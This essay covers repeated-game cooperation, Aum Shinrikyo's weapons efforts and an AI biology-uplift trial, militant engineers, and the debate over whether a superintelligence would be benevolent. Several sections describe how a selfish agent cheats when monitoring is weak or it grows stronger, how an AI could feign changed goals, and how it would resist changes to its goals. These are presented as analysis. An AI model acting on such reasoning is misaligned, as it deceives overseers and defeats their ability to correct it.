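Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means that

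δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average. The player gains 2 by cheating once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if she expects at least one later round on average. No threat could lower this threshold with these payoffs, because someone who always defects gets at least 1 per round. Milder punishments require a longer expected game. If her partner answers each defection with just one of his own, she could cheat once and then cooperate through the punishment, getting 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. She gains nothing by this if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which requires δ to be at least 2/3.

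This player is selfish, with *w* = 0 in the earlier terms, and she cooperates only because it pays.

Two complications limit the result. The first is that the players must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 100, since no punishment can follow. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two selfish players who follow this reasoning, and trust each other to follow it, end up with 100 points each when they could have had 300, so in this case better reasoning leaves both worse off. Nash doubted that people could carry the argument through 100 rounds, and expected cooperation with some aggression near the end.

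Constant defection is also still an equilibrium, however long the game lasts. If each player expects the other to defect every time, neither can gain by cooperating alone. A high δ makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but they still have to get it started.

### Axelrod's tournaments and their corrections

To find out which rule a player should follow if she doesn't know what the others will do, Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, held a tournament for computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1980). He sought entries mostly from experts in game theory and received 14. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The highest average score went to tit for tat, a tiny program from Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then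 copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, also open to readers of computer magazines, and tit for tat won again in a field of 63 programs.

The result counts against the idea that a superior player must treat life as a contest. Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won because it got many opponents to cooperate, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it didn't try to outdo the other player, and it was easy to understand.

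Later work has narrowed this lesson. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random choices. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 percent. The programs were also unusually cooperative. Entrants knew what had won the first tournament, many wrote programs that would cooperate with it, and the average program cooperated in 75 percent of its moves.

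Tit for tat also handles accidents badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random, average cooperation fell to 65 percent. Borufsen's program, which can break out of such cycles, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues also ran the old programs together with 209 newer ones. Programs trained with learning algorithms instead of designed by hand took most of the top places, and the best of the originals, again Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The winners cooperated with strong opponents and seem to have exploited weak ones.

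*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes an anniversary tournament in 2004 in which a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognize one another. Most of them sacrificed their own scores so that a few could win. By cooperating at the other entrants' expense, the team's programs took the top three places.

Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 programs. In the versions where each round could be the last, defecting programs dominated once the chance of ending reached about one in ten. That corresponds to δ = 0.9, well above the 0.5 derived earlier. The results are compatible because the derivation assumes a partner who starts by cooperating and reliably punishes defection. A random opponent may do neither, and ten rounds leave little time to find out. The Max Planck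 Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* describes the successful programs in a study of 195 strategies as nice and reciprocal, but also clever, adaptable and "slightly envious".

So cooperation often does well in these tournaments, and cleverness helps most when the opponents are varied or moves go wrong. But the tournaments didn't test what happens when players can't see exactly what their opponents did, or when some players are stronger than others.

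### When nobody notices the cheating

Real partners often can't tell whether they have been cheated. A short delivery may be due to theft or spoilage. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the victim notices each defection with probability *q*. Once he notices one, he defects forever, but a defection he misses changes nothing.

From any round onwards, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Once the victim has noticed a defection, the rest of the game is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cheating once therefore gains 2 points now but risks losing 20 from the next round on. There is a 0.9 chance of a next round and a chance *q* that the victim notices, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 × *q*, or 18*q*. Cheating gains more than it loses if *q* is below 1/9, or about 11 percent.

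If cheating is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile in every round until the victim notices, because the cheat faces the same choice each time. With a 5 percent chance of being noticed in each round, a player who always cheats can expect about 37.6 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. This advantage comes only from the weaker monitoring, since the game is expected to last as long as before and the punishment is just as severe.

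Punishing too readily also ruins cooperation. If each player defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds and both follow Nash's unforgiving rule, an accident will end their cooperation after about 50 rounds on average. People who can't tell accidents from theft must either tolerate some theft or punish some innocent people, and a clever cheat will try to make her thefts look like accidents.

### When one side is stronger

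The 0.5 threshold also assumes that open conflict is equally bad for both sides. If one side is strong enough to earn a payoff P greater than 1 from conflict, its required δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − P).

| Stronger side's payoff per round of conflict | δ needed for it to keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

The last row requires a probability greater than 1, which is impossible. A side that earns 4 from conflict and 3 from cooperation has no reason to fear that cooperation will break down, and a longer future only gives it more rounds at 4. This remains true even if the weaker side monitors perfectly and retaliates every time. The middle rows show that a growing advantage weakens cooperation well before conflict becomes the better option.

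The weaker side may still be able to secure peace by giving up part of its share. Mutual cooperation produces 6 points per round, while this conflict produces only 5 if the weaker side still gets 1 from it. If they split the 6 points so that the stronger side gets 4.5 and the weaker 1.5, both do better than by fighting. With the other payoffs unchanged, the stronger side now needs a δ of only 0.5, but the weaker side now has more to gain from cheating and needs 0.875. The peace lasts only as long as the stronger side doesn't raise its estimate of what it could win by fighting.

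Russell's argument in his talk at Westminster School depended on a temporary advantage of this kind. He preferred a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb to one afterwards, because the West would win the earlier war quickly and with much smaller losses. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which ended the argument for an early, easy war. Zagare argues more generally that restraint between nuclear powers can be perfectly rational once each can answer an attack, whereas Field thinks it took people who were not entirely rational and selfish. Either way, it helped that neither country could expect to gain from a war.

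### Trade compared with seizure

People who expect a superior agent to be peaceful often appeal to trade. They have a good argument in comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose a worker on a strong island can make 6 fishing nets or grow 12 sacks of grain in a day, while a worker on a weak island can make 1 net or grow 1 sack. The strong island is better at both, but it gives up 2 sacks of grain for each net it makes, whereas the weak island gives up only 1. If the strong island instead trades 1.5 sacks for each of the weak island's nets, both islands gain half a sack per net. On 100 nets a year, each gains 50 sacks.

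This proves that trading is better for both than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trading with taking. Taking is more profitable when the value of what is taken, minus the resources used to take it, exceeds the value of the trade that it ends. Suppose the strong island could conquer the weak one for 420 sacks' worth of men and equipment, and then grow 120 extra sacks a year on its land. Over five years, conquest yields a net 600 − 420 = 180 sacks, and trade yields 250. Over ten years, conquest yields 780 and trade 500. A ruler who plans ten years ahead instead of five will therefore invade rather than trade.

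Foresight therefore works against the weak island, although a long future kept players honest in the repeated game. The difference is that a conquered island can't punish anyone. It would do better to make itself harder to conquer. If fortifications raised the number of sacks needed for conquest to 800, ten years of conquest would yield only 400, and even the patient ruler would rather trade.

The weak island could also lose its protection because of a change on the strong island alone. If the strong island's workers learned to make 12 nets a day, they would give up 1 sack for each net, just as the weak island's workers do, and no rate of exchange would benefit both islands. The strong island would then lose no gains from trade by conquering the weak one, and it would recover what it put into the conquest in three and a half years.

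The agent in all these examples is selfish and makes no mistakes, yet it cooperates in some and cheats or robs in others. Its choice depends on whether the other side can see what it is doing, whether it can be punished, how long they expect to deal with each other and which of them is stronger. Intelligence helps it work out which case it is in. That makes a clever selfish partner more dependable than a foolish one as long as cooperation benefits her, because she won't throw away a good arrangement for a quick gain. It also makes her quicker to notice when cooperation no longer benefits her, whereas a duller partner might keep his promises out of habit.

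## Scientists and engineers in violent groups since the 1990s

The ruler of the strong island had a state to pay for his invasion, and the Nazi officials had a state to supply soldiers and trucks, but a private group that wants to kill on a large scale has to find its own money, equipment and skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

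Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. They did the study, *Aum Shinrikyo*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned the leaders closely about their biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The main source is therefore what prisoners remembered some fifteen years later, and the study warns of gaps.

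### Aum Shinrikyo's recruits

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind acupuncturist who attracted people looking for a purpose in life. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan. Peter Bergen, who writes about terrorism, notes in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that Aum recruited among "the best and brightest in Japan" and that its followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a physician.

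The group turned to violence gradually. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In late 1988 a member accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid attention. The dead man's best friend then tried to leave, and the group killed him. In 1989 members also murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this defeat prompted Asahara to stop teaching that followers would survive the apocalypse and start teaching that they should cause it.

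About a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes themselves. Each crime made it harder for them to leave because they risked prison, so even a member who had stopped believing had a selfish reason to stay. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's main observations, including that there was no evident resistance to the move from conventional weapons to chemical and biological ones. But the leaders isolated or killed dissidents, so some of the scientists may have had doubts and kept quiet.

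Scientific training didn't make the group's thinking more realistic either. Members visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to look for plans for an earthquake machine. They were also interested in mirrors in space, several miles wide, that would reflect the sun's rays.

### Why expertise fell short

Aum worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 to 1993, and as far as anyone knows, they harmed no one. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made did not get sick.

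They lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo had trained on viruses rather than bacteria. Someone who knew only that the programme's head had postgraduate training in science would have overestimated what he could do. The chemical work went much better, and Bleek thinks it depended less on this sort of skill.

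Secrecy made the shortage worse. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which reduced the risk of betrayal but kept them from using the skills of people outside the inner circle. One of the 10,000 followers may well have been better suited to the work than Endo.

The hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a programme without persuading anyone, but it also let him put people with poor judgement in charge. His lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him. After repeated failures, he decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time, though poor work by his own people was a simpler explanation. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* likewise attributes the group's failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership, which its wealth did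 not overcome.

Many research groups make up for a lack of skill by trial and error, but this was harder for Aum, which had to work in secret. In autumn 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police didn't know the group was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It didn't resume the biological work in earnest until 1992.

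RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) divides learning by such groups into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. Aum had the money to acquire a lot of knowledge, but flattery distorted how it interpreted results, and secrecy kept knowledge from people who could have used it. Cleverer scientists would have solved only part of this problem, because they would still have needed practice, colleagues and a leader willing to hear bad news. Bleek cautions, though, that Aum's failure was due as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that another group might be more competent.

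### Persistence

Despite all this, Aum killed people with sarin twice. In 1994 it attacked the city of Matsumoto to try to kill the judges in a commercial dispute. The judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died, Fox News reported. The Tokyo attack followed the next year.

Observers draw opposite lessons from the Tokyo attack. *Aum Shinrikyo*, a background article by the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that it showed "just how easy" chemical warfare is for a small group with limited means. That description doesn't fit a movement with 10,000 members and hundreds of millions of dollars. Bergen stresses how few people such a rich group killed in a crowded, enclosed place. His argument about the scale of the harm is stronger, but the number of deaths in one attack is weak evidence of how likely a determined group is to succeed eventually.

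Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-six chance of working, and the group learns nothing from its failures. The chance that at least one of four attempts works is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 percent. A group that learns from its mistakes would do better. The CNAS study therefore treats early failures as a warning that a group may succeed if it keeps trying.

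How long a group can keep trying depends partly on the authorities, who did little to stop Aum. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building in 1993, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

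Bergen's other cases also show that expertise is a poor predictor of how many people an attacker kills. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading American researcher on biological weapons, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. Ivins may not have wanted to kill as many people as he could, so the Islamic State, which openly sought mass casualties, is a better test. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it never built an effective biological weapons programme.

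### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

Bergen nevertheless expects artificial intelligence to lower these barriers. He cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction and found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. Such a test measures the information a model can provide, but Aum's experience suggests that much depends on people's practical skill in using it.

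Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other half could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks representing the skills needed to produce a virus.

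Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. They had overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

AI may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further on average, and a higher share of them reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

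Participants' behaviour suggests why the help was limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The people who used AI most did no better on the one task where enough participants succeeded to allow a comparison. Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. Over time, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

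Intelligence, as psychologists measure it, seems to have made some difference. In the internet-only group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was about as strong among those with AI, but it was not statistically significant there. Growing cells was also easier than expected. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded, although people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor. So a motivated beginner with a laboratory and eight weeks to practise can acquire some tacit knowledge.

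That laboratory was fully equipped, and nobody had to obtain materials or hide from the police, so a real group would have found the work harder. But AI models have improved since 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's (2026) online summary of its safety tests, this means the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company calls this classification conservative and runs the model with filters meant to block such help.

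Anthropic's judgement is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found, because it is partly a precaution and concerns a model released a year after the trial. The company also decided that Opus 5.5 does not meet the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The model had trouble producing new ideas and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field didn't notice. Hong and colleagues suspected that their novices also had trouble noticing errors.

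### Engineers among violent Islamists

Bergen is also worried because militant groups often recruit educated young men, who are likely to understand new technology. The best evidence on their education comes from *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?* (2009), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog. They compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities, and found information on the schooling of 284. Of these, 196 (69 percent) had at least started higher education, compared with about 12 percent of young people in the Arab world of the 1980s, when many of these men were of student age.

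Leaders leave more traces in the records than foot soldiers, so the 69 percent is probably too high. But even if everyone with missing information had no higher education, the share would be 48.5 percent. The bias can't easily explain which subjects the men had studied. Of the 178 whose subject is known, 78, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, followed by 34 in Islamic studies.

Engineers made up only 18 percent of male students in the countries for which Gambetta and Hertog had figures. They describe engineers as three to four times more common than expected because they compare odds, and odds of 44 to 56 are about 3.5 times odds of 18 to 82. The engineers' share of 44 percent was about 2.4 times the expected 18 percent, which is still a large difference.

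Gambetta and Hertog then looked at other groups.

| Group | Engineers among members with a known subject |
|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 78 of 178 |
| Violent Islamists in Western countries | 13 of 22 |
| Saudi Islamists, including some from the first row | 2 of 20 |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 10 of 93 |
| German and Austrian far right | 6 of 29 |
| American far right | 4 of 7 |
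| Left-wing groups in Europe, Japan and Latin America | Almost none |

Some of these numbers are tiny, but the absence of engineers from the left-wing groups is striking because those groups had many educated members, most of whom had studied law or the humanities.

Gambetta and Hertog reject the obvious explanation that violent groups recruit engineers to build bombs. A group needs only a few bomb-makers, they found no evidence that groups selected recruits for technical skill, and many engineers in Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had non-technical management jobs. They also doubt that groups with many engineers have been more destructive than groups such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, which drew most of their members from poorly educated people.

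The pattern could also come from chance and friendship, since founders who happen to be engineering students will recruit their classmates. But it appears in several networks that grew up independently, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Gambetta and Hertog settle on a combination of two causes, one of which is blocked careers. Engineering was among the most prestigious and selective subjects in the Middle East, but from the 1970s on, failing economies left many ambitious graduates without the jobs they had been led to expect. Saudi Arabia fits this explanation, because its engineers could find good work and few of them became militants. But the explanation works badly in the West, as Cherif (2016) points out in a review of the book that grew out of the study. Only about one in eight Western militants was known to have gone to university. Most of those whose subject is known were engineers,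 although they hadn't faced the same collapse in job prospects.

The other cause is a mindset, which Gambetta and Hertog (2016) describe in *Engineers of jihad* as a desire for order and hierarchy. A review of the book in *Reading Religion* lists the mindset's four components as proneness to disgust, a need for definite answers, a wish to keep insiders strictly apart from outsiders, and a liking for simple explanations. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of the male engineers were both religious and conservative, more than in any other field. The fields ranked the same way among students early in their courses, so engineering probably attracts such people more than it creates them. Hertog told *Maclean's* that, as social scientists, he and Gambetta had accepted the idea of personality traits "very reluctantly".

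The evidence for the mindset is indirect, because nobody tested the militants' personalities. American professors are a poor proxy for Egyptian graduates, and a survey of 16 mostly Western countries found a much weaker pattern. Engineers were also prominent in left-wing groups in Iran and Turkey in the 1970s, which suggests that local conditions can outweigh whatever draws engineers to the right.

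Whichever explanation is correct, a lack of intelligence is an unlikely cause. Doctors and scientists in the Middle East had also taken highly selective courses, and they were at least as prominent as engineers in the non-violent Islamist movements that Gambetta and Hertog examined. The violent groups, however, included 78 engineers and only 23 graduates in medicine, pharmacy or science. People of roughly similar ability therefore often chose different methods, even when they shared a broad political aim. The numbers also can't show that education makes people violent, because the militants were a tiny fraction of all engineers, and graduates with good prospects seldom joined. A person's subject helps a little in predicting which cause might attract him. His level of education helps less, since the left-wing militants were also highly educated but wanted a very different society from the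 Islamists.

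## Would a superintelligence be good? The argument since 1996

Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether better thinking changes what a person wants. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people do wrong only because they misjudge what is good, so knowledge would prevent it. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason only discovers facts and means, while desires supply the ends. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Socrates' view implies that a mind that knew everything would be good, while Hume's implies only that it would be very good at getting what it already wanted.

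### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 17-year-old American, published *Staring into the Singularity*, an online essay that urged people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Over the next few years he argued that if life has an objective meaning, a superintelligence is much more likely than humans to discover it, and will then act on it. If life has no objective meaning, he reasoned, nothing matters, so building the machine does no harm.

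Both halves of the argument have a gap. The first assumes, as Socrates did, that a mind will adopt the right goal once it finds it. The second doesn't account for people who doubt whether life has an objective meaning but would still care very much if a machine killed their children.

Yudkowsky gave up the argument in the early 2000s. In essays from 2008 about his early mistakes, he recalled that he had begun to plan for the case in which there was no objective morality for an AI to find. He then had to decide what the AI should do instead. He couldn't leave that to the AI, because a machine has no basis for choosing a goal until somebody gives it one. He came to think of a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes its design ranks highest. Such a process doesn't check its ranking against the moral truth unless its designers build it to. Yudkowsky has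 since become one of the best-known people warning against building a superintelligence at all.

Bostrom quotes a later illustration of Yudkowsky's. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have thought of her attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would notice, although it depends on the brain of whoever is looking. The young Yudkowsky had thought of goodness in the same way. That was a mistake only if goodness also depends on the brain of whoever is judging it, which many philosophers deny.

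### Three routes to benevolence

Self-interest is the most obvious of the three routes that Fox and Shulman considered in 2010. An intelligent agent may treat others well because doing so benefits it, under conditions that game theorists have worked out. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, those conditions hold only while humans and the AI have roughly equal power. A much more intelligent AI would have no reason to care about any reward or punishment that humans could deliver. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton made a related complaint, that much research on machine ethics assumes key features of a machine's situation will stay the same. A machine that behaves well because of its situation may stop when that situation changes, as it would if the machine became much more intelligent.

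In a talk on the paper, Fox gave humans' treatment of horses as an example of what happens to a weaker party. Lincoln Cannon, who reported the talk, objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. He is right that a stronger party can become kinder to a weaker one. But animal rights campaigners aren't afraid of horses or hoping for favours from them. They care about animals for the animals' own sake, so their example can't show that self-interest is enough to produce that kindness.

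An agent might also find it useful to become lastingly kind, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that rewrites itself to keep its promises. This works only if others can check the change. If humans can't read an AI's goals, the AI gains just as much by pretending. The AI also needs the trust only of those who have something to offer it. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals with each other. A group of AIs could therefore be scrupulously honest with each other and still have no reason to bind themselves to humans.

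Finally, an agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes start being kind for advantage and then learn to value kindness itself, an idea that the LessWrong entry traces to Immanuel Kant. The entry argues that a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It expects to make a billion if it keeps this goal and a thousand if it adopts human welfare as its goal instead. It can compare the two futures only by the goal it has now, so keeping that goal is a million times better. It may foresee that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but being glad doesn't count towards its current goal.

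The same reasoning protects good goals. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took the pill.

There are exceptions, in which an agent has reason to change its own goal. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become compassionate, and one that drops part of a complicated goal because storing it takes too many resources. Häggström (2021) adds blackmail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A stronger AI orders a paperclip maker to adopt the preservation of ecosystems as its goal. It threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the order is refused, and promises to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the order is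 obeyed. The paperclip maker obeys because that leads to more paperclips. It ends up with a better goal, but only because its old goal favoured the switch.

Humans are harder to fit into this picture because they often change their final goals, the things they want for their own sake. Bostrom describes people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it when it arrives. The philosopher Leonard Dung offers two replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). The first is that final goals in humans may just be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is weak, because hunger strikers put other goals ahead of food, and a parent's love doesn't look like a means of getting food or air. The second is that humans and AI systems differ so much that final goals could be independent of intelligence in AI even if they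 aren't in us. This is more convincing, but it makes the answer depend on how people build the AI.

Lincoln Cannon raised the same difficulty from the other side. Even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context, so he doubted that a rigid mind could be superintelligent. He also asked how an AI could win at chess if it destroyed everything that makes chess possible, but that gives the AI a reason to keep only a board and an opponent, not humanity. His point about competing goals is better, because the argument from self-protection is strong for an agent with one clear final goal, but an agent with many vague goals has no single standard for rejecting a change.

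### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom applied Hume's idea to machines in his orthogonality thesis. He treated intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, and argued that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom wrote "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

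Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't move an agent without a desire. Even if some beliefs can, a strong enough desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. Such an agent might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also avoids the dispute over whether some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at planning, and anyone trying to predict what a machine will do needs to know how well it plans, which is a separate question from whether philosophers would call its goals rational.

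Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

His argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter is one of the two researchers who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. AIXI does about as well as any agent could at earning rewards, whatever the rewards are for. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking it to design a program that could run in our world and would serve AIXI's goal as well as possible. If AIXI would succeed, such a program is possible.

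Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that no efficient program can exist for some goal. They must also believe that a human society desperate to build such a program would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that the same society would fail if it pursued the goal directly.

This last point is convincing about behaviour but less so about final goals. If a powerful tyrant threatened to destroy a society unless it made paperclips, its people would make them very competently, but their final goal would be survival. The example shows that intelligence can serve any end, but not that intelligent beings could want any end for its own sake. To support that second claim, Armstrong has to rely on AIXI and on the range of real human goals, including those of saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. He argues that if even one human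 has ever had a goal, engineers who can build a human-level AI could presumably give the AI that goal too.

### Could moral knowledge change a machine's goals?

Armstrong deliberately leaves aside the question of moral facts. Someone who believes in them can accept that engineers might give a superintelligence a bad goal, but argue that it would drop the goal once it learned the moral facts. This argument needs three assumptions, which Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be objective moral facts (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and anyone who judges an act right must be motivated to do it (motivational internalism), and strongly enough to act.

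Many philosophers hold at least one of these views. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent favoured internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism.

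Dung grants a strong version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers an amoralist, someone who gives excellent advice about ethics but feels no pull to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually allow that such people exist, but say that when an amoralist calls an act wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she is only repeating what other people call wrong. So internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that writes the best ethics papers in the world and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude only that its papers contained no sincere moral judgements.

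Weaker versions of internalism offer even less protection. In some, moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in practice. In others, a stronger desire can override the motivation, so a machine that was slightly reluctant to kill might do it anyway because it wanted paperclips much more.

Dung's reply succeeds against internalism as most of its supporters understand it, because a machine behaves the same way whatever we call its statements. It doesn't refute the bolder realist view that a mind without genuine moral judgement could never be superintelligent. Häggström admits that if the whole Tall Order is true, most of his reasoning fails. He doubts that it is true, but neither side has a decisive argument.

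Even a machine that did what was objectively right might not spare us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that supposes morality consists of maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design for this, so it would convert us too. Bostrom proposed a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for humans and use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to maximize pleasure.

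The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung also discusses, suspects that intelligence and moral sensitivity are connected through learning rather than logic. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral and other features of a situation together, with each skill helping the other. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. That is a good reply to arguments from knowledge alone, but Railton is talking about responsiveness, which may include motivation. Because his claim is about how minds learn, only evidence from real minds can settle it.

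Pearce thinks that knowledge would motivate a superintelligence through empathy. What he calls a "full-spectrum" superintelligence could take the perspective of every other creature as well as solve problems. He regards indifference to another creature's agony as a kind of ignorance that a mind sharing the agony would not have. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone touch another person, experience a mild form of this sharing.

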